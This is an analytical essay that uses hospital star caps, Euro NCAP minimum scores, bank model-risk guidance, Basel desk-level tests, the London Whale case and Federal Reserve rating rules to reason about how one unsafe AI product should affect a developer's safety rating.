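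The cap prevents any hospital with poor safety results from being rated among the best, but it doesn't affect average hospitals. The reduction takes a star from almost every hospital with poor safety results, including those whose scores those results have already lowered. Taking 20 points from A for its bad system would be similar to the reduction. A would score 51.7, still below B, but it could regain those points by improving other things.

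The requirement for three safety measures keeps a hospital from losing its fifth star over a single unlucky result. According to CMS's figures, it also exempts 844 of the rated hospitals, about a quarter, from the cap because they have fewer than three safety measures. If an AI rater copied this requirement without also requiring tests, a developer could avoid the cap by having very few test results.

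Another drawback of a relative threshold is that a quarter of hospitals will be in the lowest quarter even if all of them become much safer. Among nine AI developers, about two would always fall below a similar threshold, whether their products were dangerous or merely a little worse than everyone else's. A fixed standard makes more sense for a group this small.

Patients can't easily see the cap either, because CMS does not mark the affected hospitals on its public website. CMS also leaves this out of the reports it sends to hospitals, so a hospital has to compare its underlying score with the published ranges for each star to find out whether it was capped. An AI rater could avoid this by publishing both of A's numbers, 71.7 before the cap and 40 after it, and naming the system that triggered the cap.

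### Minimum scores for cars

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings for European buyers, uses a rule much closer to a minimum. Its current *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides a car's safety into four areas: safe driving (features such as driver monitoring), crash avoidance (systems such as automatic braking), crash protection (what happens to people in an impact), and post-crash safety (help for rescuers). For each star level, a car needs a minimum percentage in every area. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score principle".

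The scheme has lower thresholds in two of the areas for its first two years. The table compares the five-star requirements with the BMW iX3's results, which the motoring magazine Autotouring uses as an example.

| | Safe driving | Crash avoidance | Crash protection | Post-crash safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars in 2026 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Five stars in 2027 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
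| Five stars from 2028 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| BMW iX3 | 73% | 82% | 86% | 95% |

The threshold for each area drops by ten percentage points with each star below the fifth. The BMW got five stars in 2026, but the same scores would earn only four under the 2028 thresholds. Its weighted average of 83.5% wouldn't raise the rating, because Euro NCAP uses that average only to choose the best car in each class at the end of the year.

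Star bands make a minimum less sensitive to small errors, except near a threshold. Rounding makes the sensitivity there worse, because Euro NCAP rounds area scores down, so 79.9% becomes 79%. The rules therefore let a car use up to five spare points from one of the first three areas to reach a higher star level in a neighbouring area. Euro NCAP introduced this mainly to make the ratings more stable, and partly because technology in neighbouring areas can prevent injuries in similar crashes. The BMW would still miss the fifth star in 2028, because it would be seven points short in safe driving and have only two to spare in crash avoidance.

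A separate cap deals with severe weaknesses that an area score could hide. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a car can't get a fifth star if a critical body region, such as the head or chest, scores zero in the crash tests. This cap is severity-triggered because it applies only to regions where an injury is likely to be grave.

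Taking the lowest area score can still hide weaknesses within an area. According to Autotouring, the BMW scored only 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and 17% for protecting their pelvises. These results count towards crash protection, where the car's other results made up for them. If protecting pedestrians and cyclists had been a separate area with the same thresholds as crash protection, the BMW would have got three stars. Taking the lowest score among a developer's AI systems has the same problem if each system's score is an average. A homework helper could get 80 overall because it refuses to help with weapons and still be bad at recognising a child in distress.

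If a rater applied Euro NCAP's full thresholds to process and each system separately, B would get two stars and A would get none. But Euro NCAP rates one car at a time, and every driver of that car depends on all four areas. Its method is closer to taking the minimum across the safeguards and hazards of a single AI system. A hospital is more like a developer because it is a whole organisation, but CMS measures safety across the hospital rather than looking for its worst ward. Neither scheme addresses how much one bad product should count against a company that makes many.

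## How banks handle one bad model

Banks have more experience than AI raters in dealing with one bad model among many. A large bank uses many quantitative models to price trades, decide who gets a loan and estimate how much it could lose, and some of them will be wrong.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It was the main American text on model risk in banking for fifteen years, until the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

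Neither text is a rule for AI developers. The new one excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It doesn't cover even a bank's own chatbot, and it sets no enforceable standards for the models it does cover. It is useful here only as an analogy, though a detailed one.

### From the inventory to limits on use

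A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The Federal Reserve describes this as common industry practice and says a good inventory holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together.

The bank then works out how much each model matters, or its materiality, which the 2026 guidance bases on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight the model's output carries in business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps manage financial risk generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. More material models get more rigorous oversight.

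Banks use "inherent risk" a little differently from AI raters. For a bank, it describes how easily a model could be wrong, which depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Banks mostly treat the damage a wrong answer could do as part of materiality.

Larkfield's training-compute threshold is closer to a measure of complexity than of materiality, which is why it failed to flag Wren. A bank that judged Wren by its 60 million users and the children among them would have ranked it among its most material models. The guidance lets a bank do little about an immaterial model, but the bank still has to watch for conditions that would make the model material. If Larkfield had required a full review at a million weekly users, Wren would have had one long before it reached 60 million.

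The next step is validation. People other than the developers check whether the model works and where it stops working, by examining its design and comparing its outputs with what later happened. Both texts call the principle behind this "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and OCC say depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in the model passing, understand it well enough to find its faults, and have enough authority to get those faults fixed.

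Influence is probably the hardest of these to judge from outside, because any company can show a powerful committee on its organisation chart. The 2011 guidance suggests looking for cases in which validation changed a model or its use. A rater could similarly check whether Larkfield's board committee has ever delayed or altered a release. If it hasn't, its power to stop one is untested.

The 2011 text also warns against relying on a model's users to find its faults. Users are less likely to question a result that favours them, and they may assume a model is sound because decisions based on it have been profitable.

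Banks keep monitoring a model once it is in use, since customers, products and markets change. A bank should consider fresh analysis before extending a model to a new purpose. According to the 2011 guidance, a model probably needs rebuilding if staff often overrule it and get better results when they do.

When validators find significant deficiencies, the 2011 text says the bank should either not use the model or use it only "under very tight constraints" until it has fixed them. If a fix isn't possible, the bank should reject the model. Nothing in this procedure lets a bank offset a bad model with good ones, however many it has.

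### What changed in 2026

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes warrant |
| Independence of validators | Generally people with no role in developing or using the model | Enough independence to be objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
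| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are scarce, with other controls | Possible if, for example, the business need is urgent, with other controls |
| Model found to be seriously flawed | No use, or tight constraints, until fixed | Bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Consequence of ignoring the guidance | Examiners treated it as binding | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

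The last row comes partly from the law firm Davis Polk (2026), which writes that examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law. The agencies deliberately ended that, but they kept the power to act against a bank whose poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI that the new guidance leaves out.

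Both texts advise banks to assess model risk individually and in aggregate, so this advice is not new. Aggregate risk comes from models that feed into one another or share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose a bank has ten models, each with a 1% chance of a serious error this year. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10²⁰. If all ten instead fail whenever a shared price feed is wrong, and that feed has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance is at least 1%.

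Banks assess model risk in aggregate because several models can be more dangerous together than their separate results would suggest. An AI developer can create this problem by sharing filters between products or by training each new model on the outputs of the last. The aggregate view therefore doesn't justify averaging results across a developer's models.

Neither text has a formula for combining the two assessments, and neither produces a grade.

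### Permission for one desk at a time

The international rules on market risk (losses from price changes) are much more mechanical. They come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them.

Banks must hold capital, money from their owners that can absorb losses, against the positions they trade. They can calculate the amount with a standardised approach that regulators specify, or with their own models if their supervisor agrees. A bank that uses its own models is tempted to calculate a low requirement, so the supervisor gives approval in steps.

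The general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* first require a bank to show that its risk management and its bank-wide model are sound. The bank needs an independent risk control unit, a separate unit that validates the models at least once a year, and an actively involved board. It then nominates the trading desks for which it wants to use its own models. The supervisor decides which of those desks may do so and can later withdraw permission from a single desk.

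A bank needs good risk management before it can use its own models for any trading desk, however well an individual model performs. But even with excellent risk management, the bank gets no allowance for a desk that fails its tests.

A separate chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out those tests. One is backtesting, which compares a desk's forecast value at risk (VaR) with its actual results. VaR at the 99% level is the loss that the desk should exceed on about one day in a hundred. Each day that it does is called an exception.

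The other test, profit and loss attribution, checks whether the model leaves out important risks. It compares two calculations of what the desk's end-of-day positions gained or lost the next day, one from the risk model and one from the systems traders use to value those positions. The Spearman correlation shows whether the two calculations rank the last 250 trading days in a similar order, from worst to best. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic shows whether the sizes of the gains and losses are similar. For any level of profit or loss, each calculation puts some share of the days below that level, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

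| Test of a desk | Passes | In between | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in 12 months at the 99% level | 12 or fewer | – | More than 12 |
| Exceptions in 12 months at the 97.5% level | 30 or fewer | – | More than 30 |
| Spearman correlation | Above 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.80 | Below 0.70 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.12 | Above 0.12 |

A desk must pass every test, and strong results on one do not offset a failure on another. A desk that fails any test can keep trading, but it must replace its own risk estimate with the standardised approach. The bank's other desks can keep using their own models. A result between pass and fail on the attribution test brings a capital surcharge. To regain permission to use its own model after failing the attribution test, a desk must clearly pass that test again and also meet the backtesting limits over the past 12 months.

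The backtest is quite lenient. In 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions at the 99% level. If days are independent, its chance of failing by producing more than 12 is about two in a million. That leniency also lets some bad models pass. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, a model that understates VaR by a fifth will average about eight exceptions a year and pass roughly 95% of the time. One that understates it by half will average about 31 and almost certainly fail.

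If the bank can't calculate a trading desk's VaR or profit for a day, that day counts as an exception against the desk. An AI rater worried about developers leaving products untested because they might score badly would do better to copy this rule than the exemption for hospitals that report few safety measures.

Every quarter, the bank checks that at least 10% of its total capital requirement for market risk comes from desks that pass. If less does, the bank can't use its own models at all. Suppose the total is $100 million, with $12 million from passing desks. Then one of those desks, which accounts for $3 million, fails, and its requirement doubles to $6 million under the standardised approach. The remaining passing desks now account for $9 million of $103 million, or 8.7%, so they lose permission to use their models too.

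The bank-wide model also has its own backtest at the 99% level. If the model has up to four exceptions in 250 days, the bank multiplies its result by 1.5 to get the capital requirement. The multiplier rises in steps from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine. At ten or more, it is 2.00, or the supervisor may forbid the model. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of at least five exceptions, which is why the penalty for five to nine is only a higher multiplier. Its chance of ten or more is about one in 4,000.

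So one failing desk doesn't end the bank's permission to use its own models, but widespread failure does. If the desk-level rule were applied to Larkfield, the rater would still accept the company's own safety evidence for Heron and Plover, but would use a cautious outside estimate of Wren's risk. Wren alone would not cap the company's rating. But the failing desk's capital is added to the bank's total rather than averaged with that of the better desks, so their results don't dilute it. This is closer to adding up the risks of a developer's systems than to any of the rules for combining scores.

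These rules are taking effect slowly. The Basel text formally took effect on 1 January 2023. The EU will apply its version from 1 January 2027, with a multiplier that offsets any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029, according to the bank lobby group AFME (2026). The UK will introduce the standardised approach in 2027, but Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional Provision Regulations 2026* (2026) reports that the new requirements for internal models won't apply until 1 January 2028, so that British banks don't move too far ahead of other countries. Until then, banks can keep using their existing models. The European Commission (2026) noted that the United States published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 for a 90-day consultation.

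Regulators are also relaxing the tests before they begin. According to Pithia and Lagan's *FRTB regulation*, the UK regulator has proposed a longer monitoring period for the attribution test, partly to encourage more banks to use internal models. The desk-by-desk approach is carefully designed, but neither the EU nor the UK can yet show how often desks fail or whether the consequences improve their models.

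### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on one portfolio while relying on a faulty new risk model. The best sources are the bank's task force report from January 2013 and a Senate subcommittee's report from that March.

The portfolio held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. It belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Bruno Iksil, one of the office's London traders, took positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

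In January 2012 the portfolio's growth pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million, and senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledged that they expected the breach to end because the Chief Investment Office was about to get a new VaR model that would show less risk. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the unit, approved the new model at the end of the month. The new model cut the unit's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report, although the traders had not reduced their positions.

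An analyst with no experience building VaR models developed this one inside the unit. It ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. The Model Review Group called this process error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate the calculation. The task force found that nobody checked whether the unit had done so. The Model Review Group had also required only limited backtesting.

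One of the spreadsheets contained a wrong formula. To measure how much a price had moved, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new values. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

The sum is twice the average, so every movement came out at half its size. A rise from 100 to 110 counted as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported the task force's finding that the error lowered the portfolio's VaR. The task force did not know how much the error had lowered VaR, when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument, so it couldn't establish that this one formula explained why VaR halved.

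The traders kept buying once the reported risk was back under the limit. The Senate report found that the net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March. In April the bank told investors that the unit's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. On 10 May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The Senate report put the eventual loss at $6.2 billion or more.

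People chose the trades, so how much of the loss the model caused is debatable. Under the old model, the unit would have had to shrink the portfolio or openly ask for a permanently higher limit, and either might have stopped the trades in February. But the Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and the trading continued despite them. Another of the bank's models estimated in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a risk manager in the unit dismissed its numbers as "garbage". The unit might well have ignored an accurate VaR too.

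A backtest like Basel's might not have caught the error in time either. A model that reports half the true VaR would take about five months, on average, to produce its thirteenth exception at the 99% level, and the bank used this one for about three and a half. Backtests also depend on honest records of profit and loss. The Senate report found that the traders had hidden losses by valuing their positions too favourably, which would have reduced the number of exceptions.

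### Did the rest of the bank make up for it?

Some evidence supports the claim that the bank's wider process offset the failure. JPMorgan earned a record $21.3 billion in 2012 despite the loss, and it never came close to collapse. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, the bank also replaced the managers responsible, reclaimed pay from those most closely involved, and changed how it governed its models. The board cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's total pay from $23 million to $11.5 million.

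Most of this shows that the bank was rich. JPMorgan Chase's *Financial Results 4Q12* (2013) gives its core capital as $140 billion, so the $6.2 billion loss was about 4% of it. A second bank with the same committees, spreadsheets and trades but only $14 billion of capital would have lost 44% of it and might well have failed. The two banks would have had identical governance, so whether a bank survives can't be the measure of its governance.

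To judge governance, a rater has to look at the controls that were supposed to stop a bad model. SR 11-7 had been out for nine months when JPMorgan approved the new VaR model. It warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk" and advised tight constraints on any model with significant deficiencies. JPMorgan had an independent review group, risk limits and a risk committee, much as the guidance recommended. The review group saw the deficiency but approved the model on a condition that nobody enforced.

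The unit's own risk staff did no better. The finance magazine CFO reported that the unit's risk committee met infrequently and that some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. A new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions. In the terms of the 2011 guidance, the people who wanted the model had an incentive to see it pass, the person who built it lacked experience, and the people who had the power to refuse it didn't do so. The bank's task force called the unit's judgement, execution and escalation "poor".

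The case therefore resembles the version of Wren's story in which staff warned about the product and executives launched it anyway. A rater who thought well of JPMorgan's model governance in 2011 should have lowered that opinion sharply in 2012, and should not have raised it again just because the mortgage business had a good year.

The repairs, by contrast, are evidence about governance from mid-2012 onwards. They deserve some credit, but less than the bank's filing implies, because most of the account comes from JPMorgan itself and the bank didn't act entirely by choice. Two days before publishing the task force's report, it signed consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required many of the same changes.

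The rest of the bank did still make up for the loss financially, because a dollar earned on mortgages replaces a dollar lost on derivatives. Anyone who wants to know whether JPMorgan can repay its depositors should add the two together, which is a good reason to let strength offset weakness in a solvency rating. The harms AI developers cause mostly fall on other people and can't be offset in this way. Larkfield could use its income from Heron to compensate a family harmed by Wren, but the money would not undo the harm.

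## How bank supervisors treat one failing part

Bank supervisors grade whole banks, so they too must decide how much one failing part should count. In January 2026, the Federal Reserve changed its rule for the largest American banks. Until then, a bank lost the legal status of "well managed" if it received a single deficient grade. A bank can now keep that status with one deficient grade, unless the deficiency is severe.

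### Three components and four grades

The rating applies to holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, if they have at least $100 billion in assets. For the American holding companies of foreign banks, the threshold is $50 billion. The Fed grades each company on three components. Capital covers how much capital the company holds and how well it plans for future needs. Liquidity is its ability to pay out cash when customers and lenders want it. Governance and controls is the closest to what an AI rater would call process.

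The notice announcing the change, in the Federal Register (2025), defines four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Broadly Meets Expectations | The company is strong enough to stay safe through a range of conditions |
| Conditionally Meets Expectations | Material weaknesses may put its future safety at risk if it does not fix them in the normal course of business |
| Deficient-1 | Deficiencies put its future safety at significant risk, but do not materially threaten its present condition |
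| Deficient-2 | Deficiencies threaten its safety now, or have already made it unsafe |

The Fed uses these grades to decide whether the company is well managed, but does not combine them into an overall grade. A well-managed company whose banks are also well managed can become a financial holding company and move into businesses such as underwriting securities. It can also buy certain financial firms without the Fed's prior approval. A company that loses the status keeps its existing customers and branches, but it may need permission to expand.

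The penalty may be milder than it sounds. One commenter pointed out that the Fed has never revoked a company's status as a financial holding company. The Fed replied that losing "well managed" status has consequences of its own.

### One deficiency allowed

When the Fed adopted the rating in 2018, it reasoned that a bank was not in satisfactory condition unless it was sound in all three areas. The revised rule took effect on 16 January 2026:

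| Grades on the three components | 2018 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| All Conditionally Meets or better | Well managed | Well managed |
| One Deficient-1, the others Conditionally Meets or better | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Two or three Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Not well managed |
| Any Deficient-2 | Not well managed | Not well managed |

The Fed also used to presume that any deficient grade would lead to an enforcement action. It now decides case by case after a Deficient-1, but still presumes formal action after a Deficient-2.

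The two deficient grades differ mainly in whether the danger is already present. Wren's weak safeguards expose children to dangerous advice today, so it resembles a Deficient-2. If Larkfield's rater copied the new rule and graded products this way, Larkfield would still lose its status because of Wren. It would keep that status if its only deficient product had a serious flaw that did not yet threaten anyone.

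Tolerating one deficiency protects companies from a rater's mistakes. If examiners wrongly gave a sound bank a Deficient-1 on each of the three components 10% of the time, and the errors were independent, the old rule would remove the bank's "well managed" status 27% of the time and the new rule about 3%. But the new rule also lets a bank with one real deficiency keep that status. For an AI rater, retesting is a better remedy because it corrects errors without excusing real failures.

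The new rule also treats the three components alike, which can produce odd results. Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have at least one F, and all of them would fail under the Fed's old rule if an F counted as a Deficient-1. Of those six, only Meta would pass under the new rule, because the other five have two or more Fs. Meta's one F is for existential safety, which some readers consider the most important domain in the index.

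### Every subsidiary bank has to pass

The closest parallel to a riskiest-model rule is a separate requirement that the Fed did not change. A holding company qualifies as a financial holding company only if it and all its subsidiary banks are well managed and well capitalised. One unsatisfactory bank can therefore keep the whole group from qualifying, however good the parent's grades are.

Each subsidiary bank gets its own rating, known as CAMELS after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 and assign an overall (composite) grade. A bank counts as well managed if its composite grade is 1 or 2 and its management grade, if it has one, is at least satisfactory.

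A bank can get a 3 for earnings and still have a composite rating of 2, so strengths can offset a weakness within one bank. But a good bank can't make up for a bad one elsewhere in the group. Under the same rule, Larkfield's careful monitoring of Wren could compensate for slightly weak filters on Wren, but its safeguards on Heron could not. This seems right, since Heron's safeguards don't protect Wren's users.

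The penalty is also worth copying where someone has the power to impose it. Under it, Larkfield could keep selling Heron and Plover but would need outside approval before launching another mass-market app. Publishing a grade does not by itself impose that limit, but a regulator or a large customer could use the grade to decide when to impose it.

A subsidiary bank is a company with its own board, capital and examiners, while one team at Larkfield may build several AI products with the same filters. A fault in Wren may therefore be stronger evidence about Larkfield's other products than a problem at one bank would be about the rest of its group. A rater who required every system to pass would also need to exempt harmless ones, such as the paint-colour chatbot.

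The Fed's estimates show how much work the subsidiary requirement does. They cover the 36 companies that were subject to the rating in the third quarter of 2025:

| Companies not well managed | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the holding company's grades | 17 | 10 |
| Also counting the ratings of its banks | 17 | 14 |

The second row also includes the ratings of foreign banks' American branches and operations. Of the 17 companies, three failed only because of the holding company's grades, while the other 14 also had an unsatisfactory rating below the holding company.

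Almost half the holding companies, 17 in all, had lost the status under the old rule. The new rule cleared seven of them on their own grades, but four of those seven still had a subsidiary with an unsatisfactory rating, as did all ten that it did not clear. The requirement for subsidiaries alone would therefore have kept the status from 14 of the 17. In that quarter, the new rule for the parent's grades excluded no company that the subsidiaries' ratings would have let through.

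The Fed expects the true effect to be between three and seven companies. The lower figure is based on the assumption that no other rating changes, although a foreign bank's holding-company grades affect the rating of its combined American operations. The higher figure does not account for lower-level ratings.

The share of companies that count as well managed rose between the end of December 2025 and the end of January 2026, an increase that the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* attributes to the new definition. Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, put the new share at roughly 80%, sharply higher than in 2024. The Fed's more generous estimate for the previous autumn implied 72%, so some banks' grades had probably improved as well.

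The headline alone could mislead readers into thinking that large banks had become much better managed in a month. Counts of supervisors' warnings have also become harder to interpret, because in February the Federal Reserve began reviewing its outstanding warnings and closing or downgrading those that do not fit its revised standards. If an AI rater relaxes a cap, it should publish results under both the old and new rules for a while, so that readers can see which companies improved and which only met an easier standard.

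### Strong banks with bad grades

The Fed saw a possible mismatch between large banks' ratings and their condition, because many had failing grades even though their finances looked strong. In the second quarter of 2025, companies not rated well managed had a core capital ratio about 3 percentage points higher than companies that were rated well managed. This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets, and had averaged about 13.4% across large institutions since 2020. The 2025 stress test also found that large banks could get through a severe recession and keep lending.

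Some of the ten commenters on the proposal disputed that inference. One noted that Congress requires supervisors to judge capital and management separately, because a bank with plenty of capital may still be badly run. Others objected that the only recession in the data was the Covid one, when governments intervened on an unusual scale. A commenter who preferred the leverage ratio, which does not weight assets by risk, argued that some measures of capital had fallen along with the grades.

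The Fed agreed that the two judgements are separate, but said that financial strength is part of what "well managed" means under this rating. It defended the risk-weighted ratio and noted that it could study only the years since the rating began.

Even with those replies, the capital figures are weak evidence that the grades were wrong. A bank might hold extra capital because its managers or supervisors know that its controls are poor. A bank can also have plenty of capital while its controls are poor, as JPMorgan did in 2012.

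The comparison of growth rates has a similar problem:

| Companies | Average yearly growth in assets |
|---|---|
| Always well managed | 6.7% |
| In the year before losing the status | 3.5% |
| In the year after losing it | 1.1% |

Loans followed the same pattern. The Fed suggested that the new rule could promote growth but warned that the figures do not isolate the effect of losing the status. The problems that led to the downgrade might have slowed the bank's growth, and so might the work of fixing them. The downgraded companies were already growing at about half the rate of the others, which makes both explanations plausible.

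A badly run bank may also need to grow more slowly. Commenters cited research that links rapid growth with distress, particularly when banks grow through acquisitions. The Fed cited other research in which some asset purchases created value for shareholders. It also argued that a bank growing dangerously would still receive worse grades, but that depends on examiners noticing the danger in time.

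### The dissent

The Fed gave two other reasons for the change that do not depend on those figures. It wrote that, in its experience since 2018, a company with one Deficient-1 and two acceptable grades is generally strong enough to stay safe. It also wanted to match its other rating systems, none of which lets a single component decide the overall result. The drawbacks it expected were slightly more risk-taking and slightly less pressure to fix a single deficiency, though the threat of a Deficient-2 would remain.

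Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the change. His *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2025) described a bank that the new rule counts as well managed despite a Conditionally Meets for capital and a Deficient-1 for governance and controls. By the Fed's definitions, such a bank has material weaknesses in its capital or its planning, and deficiencies that put its future safety at significant risk. It could be failing at cybersecurity, internal audit, consumer compliance and the prevention of money laundering all at once.

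The example shows a weakness in counting deficient grades. A Deficient-1 can reflect one contained problem, as the Fed emphasised, or the collection of failures that Barr described, but either counts as one deficient grade. A bank also gets the same result under the rule whether its other two grades are Broadly Meets or Conditionally Meets.

Barr preferred a composite rating, in which supervisors would judge the whole company, including its management. The Fed had raised this option in its proposal, but no commenter supported it and several argued against it. A lenient supervisor could use a composite to excuse the bank in the example, so it would not necessarily be stricter. But it would let supervisors consider what had gone wrong and why.

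That advantage depends on what the supervisor knows. Bank examiners can question staff and read confidential files. An AI rater working from public documents has much less information, and companies would find it harder to predict or challenge the rater's overall judgement. For such a rater, a published rule with a short written reason for every exception seems safer than an open-ended composite rating.

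Barr also considered the change unlawful. The law requires a satisfactory management rating, "if given", and in his view the grade for governance and controls is a management rating. The Fed replied that it has never designated any of the three component grades as a management rating, because each covers part of a company's management. The grade for capital, for example, also covers how well the company plans and oversees its capital.

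This dispute mattered little under the old rule, since a deficient grade on any component removed the status anyway. Under the new rule, it determines whether strong finances can make up for deficient governance. If the Fed is right, the parent company never has to meet the law's separate standard for management, because management is spread across all three grades. An AI rater could create the same gap by requiring a minimum "product safety" grade while spreading product safety across several domains and giving it no grade of its own.

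### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Several commenters noted that its holding company would have counted as well managed under the proposed rule. The Fed did not dispute this. It replied that the failure involved problems with risk management and supervision that went well beyond the company's "well managed" status.

That March, Barr, who then led the Fed's bank supervision, told the Senate that supervisors had rated the bank's governance and controls Deficient-1 in the summer of 2022 and lowered its management rating to "fair". Under the old rule, the Deficient-1 was enough to remove the status and restrict the company's growth. The commenters are right about the new rule only if the grades for capital and liquidity were both acceptable, even though the bank was months away from failing in a run.

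The commenters are right about the holding company's grades, but the requirement for subsidiaries might have changed the outcome. Barr's wording suggests that "Fair", which is below satisfactory on the supervisors' scale, was the subsidiary bank's own management grade. If so, the group would have failed that requirement under either rule.

Under the old rule, supervisors did detect a problem, but the bank still failed. Restricting acquisitions could do little about the long-term bonds the bank already owned, which had lost value as interest rates rose. Similarly, stopping Larkfield from launching new products would not protect people already using Wren.

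The case also supports a commenter on the other side, who argued that supervisors had raised many minor management issues but failed to identify and correct the serious weaknesses in capital and liquidity. A deficient governance grade is of limited use if nobody works out what problems the bad governance has caused. An AI rater that lowers a developer's process score should then examine the developer's products more closely, starting with those the weak process was supposed to check.

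The argument over what went wrong continues. In September 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current head of supervision, received early results from a new review of the failure. She said the results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

### How much management should count

Supervisors are also reconsidering how much weight to give management in CAMELS. Since 1996, the instructions have required examiners to give management "special consideration" when choosing a bank's composite grade. In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which recommends common standards for bank supervisors, proposed deleting that requirement.

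The Federal Register proposal is based partly on an analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025, in which management appeared to be the component that most influenced composite ratings, particularly in recent years. Banks had complained that management counted for too much. The FFIEC wanted examiners to weigh all six components in a more balanced way and concentrate on material financial risk.

The management grade can move with the composite even if examiners give it no extra weight, because poor managers tend to produce bad loans and weak liquidity. Problems may also appear in the management grade before they appear in the others. Its influence is therefore not proof that examiners weight it too heavily.

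Other parts of the proposal would make it harder for examiners to give a bad management grade. A bank would generally get a 3 or worse only if its weak risk management had created material financial risk, with exceptions for unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets and significant violations of the law. Examiners would also stop considering some factors when grading management, including succession planning and how a bank responds to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.

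An AI rater should keep that last factor. JPMorgan would have done badly on it because it hadn't automated its spreadsheets. One of the best ways to find out whether Larkfield's safety process works is to ask which of the testers' recommendations the company carried out.

The FFIEC also asked whether it should be rare for management to get a bad grade when every other component is satisfactory. Banks hope that good financial results will excuse bad process, which is the reverse of Larkfield's hope that good process will excuse a bad product. The argument for excusing the banks is that controls exist to produce good results. The argument against is that a bank can do well for years before a hidden weakness causes losses, and a developer can also avoid harm for years through luck.

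Rossi (2026) criticized the proposal in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, arguing that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reported that the industry, by contrast, wanted tighter limits on downgrades and possibly no management grades at all. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all told the FFIEC that the ambiguity of "material financial risk" would cause trouble later. A cap that depends on "serious harm" would invite the same objection, so an AI rater should define the phrase before applying the cap.

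On 4 December 2026, FFIEC (2026) announced a final version of the revised CAMELS rating system and recommended that the agencies adopt it. The new system keeps the basic structure and focuses on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. The announcement does not mention the special consideration for management. The OCC will take longer to adopt the new system and expects to issue its own proposal shortly. Its examiners will keep using the old version until that process is complete, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

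### Do the ratings predict failure?

Whether supervisors should change the weight of management depends partly on how well the existing ratings work. The May proposal in the Federal Register cites 2025 research by Correia and colleagues suggesting that the current ratings are more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. The FFIEC acknowledged that its revisions could make the ratings less informative, although it considered this unlikely. Commenters on the Fed's rule for large banks also cited research by the agencies in which ratings predicted banks' later performance better than purely financial measures.

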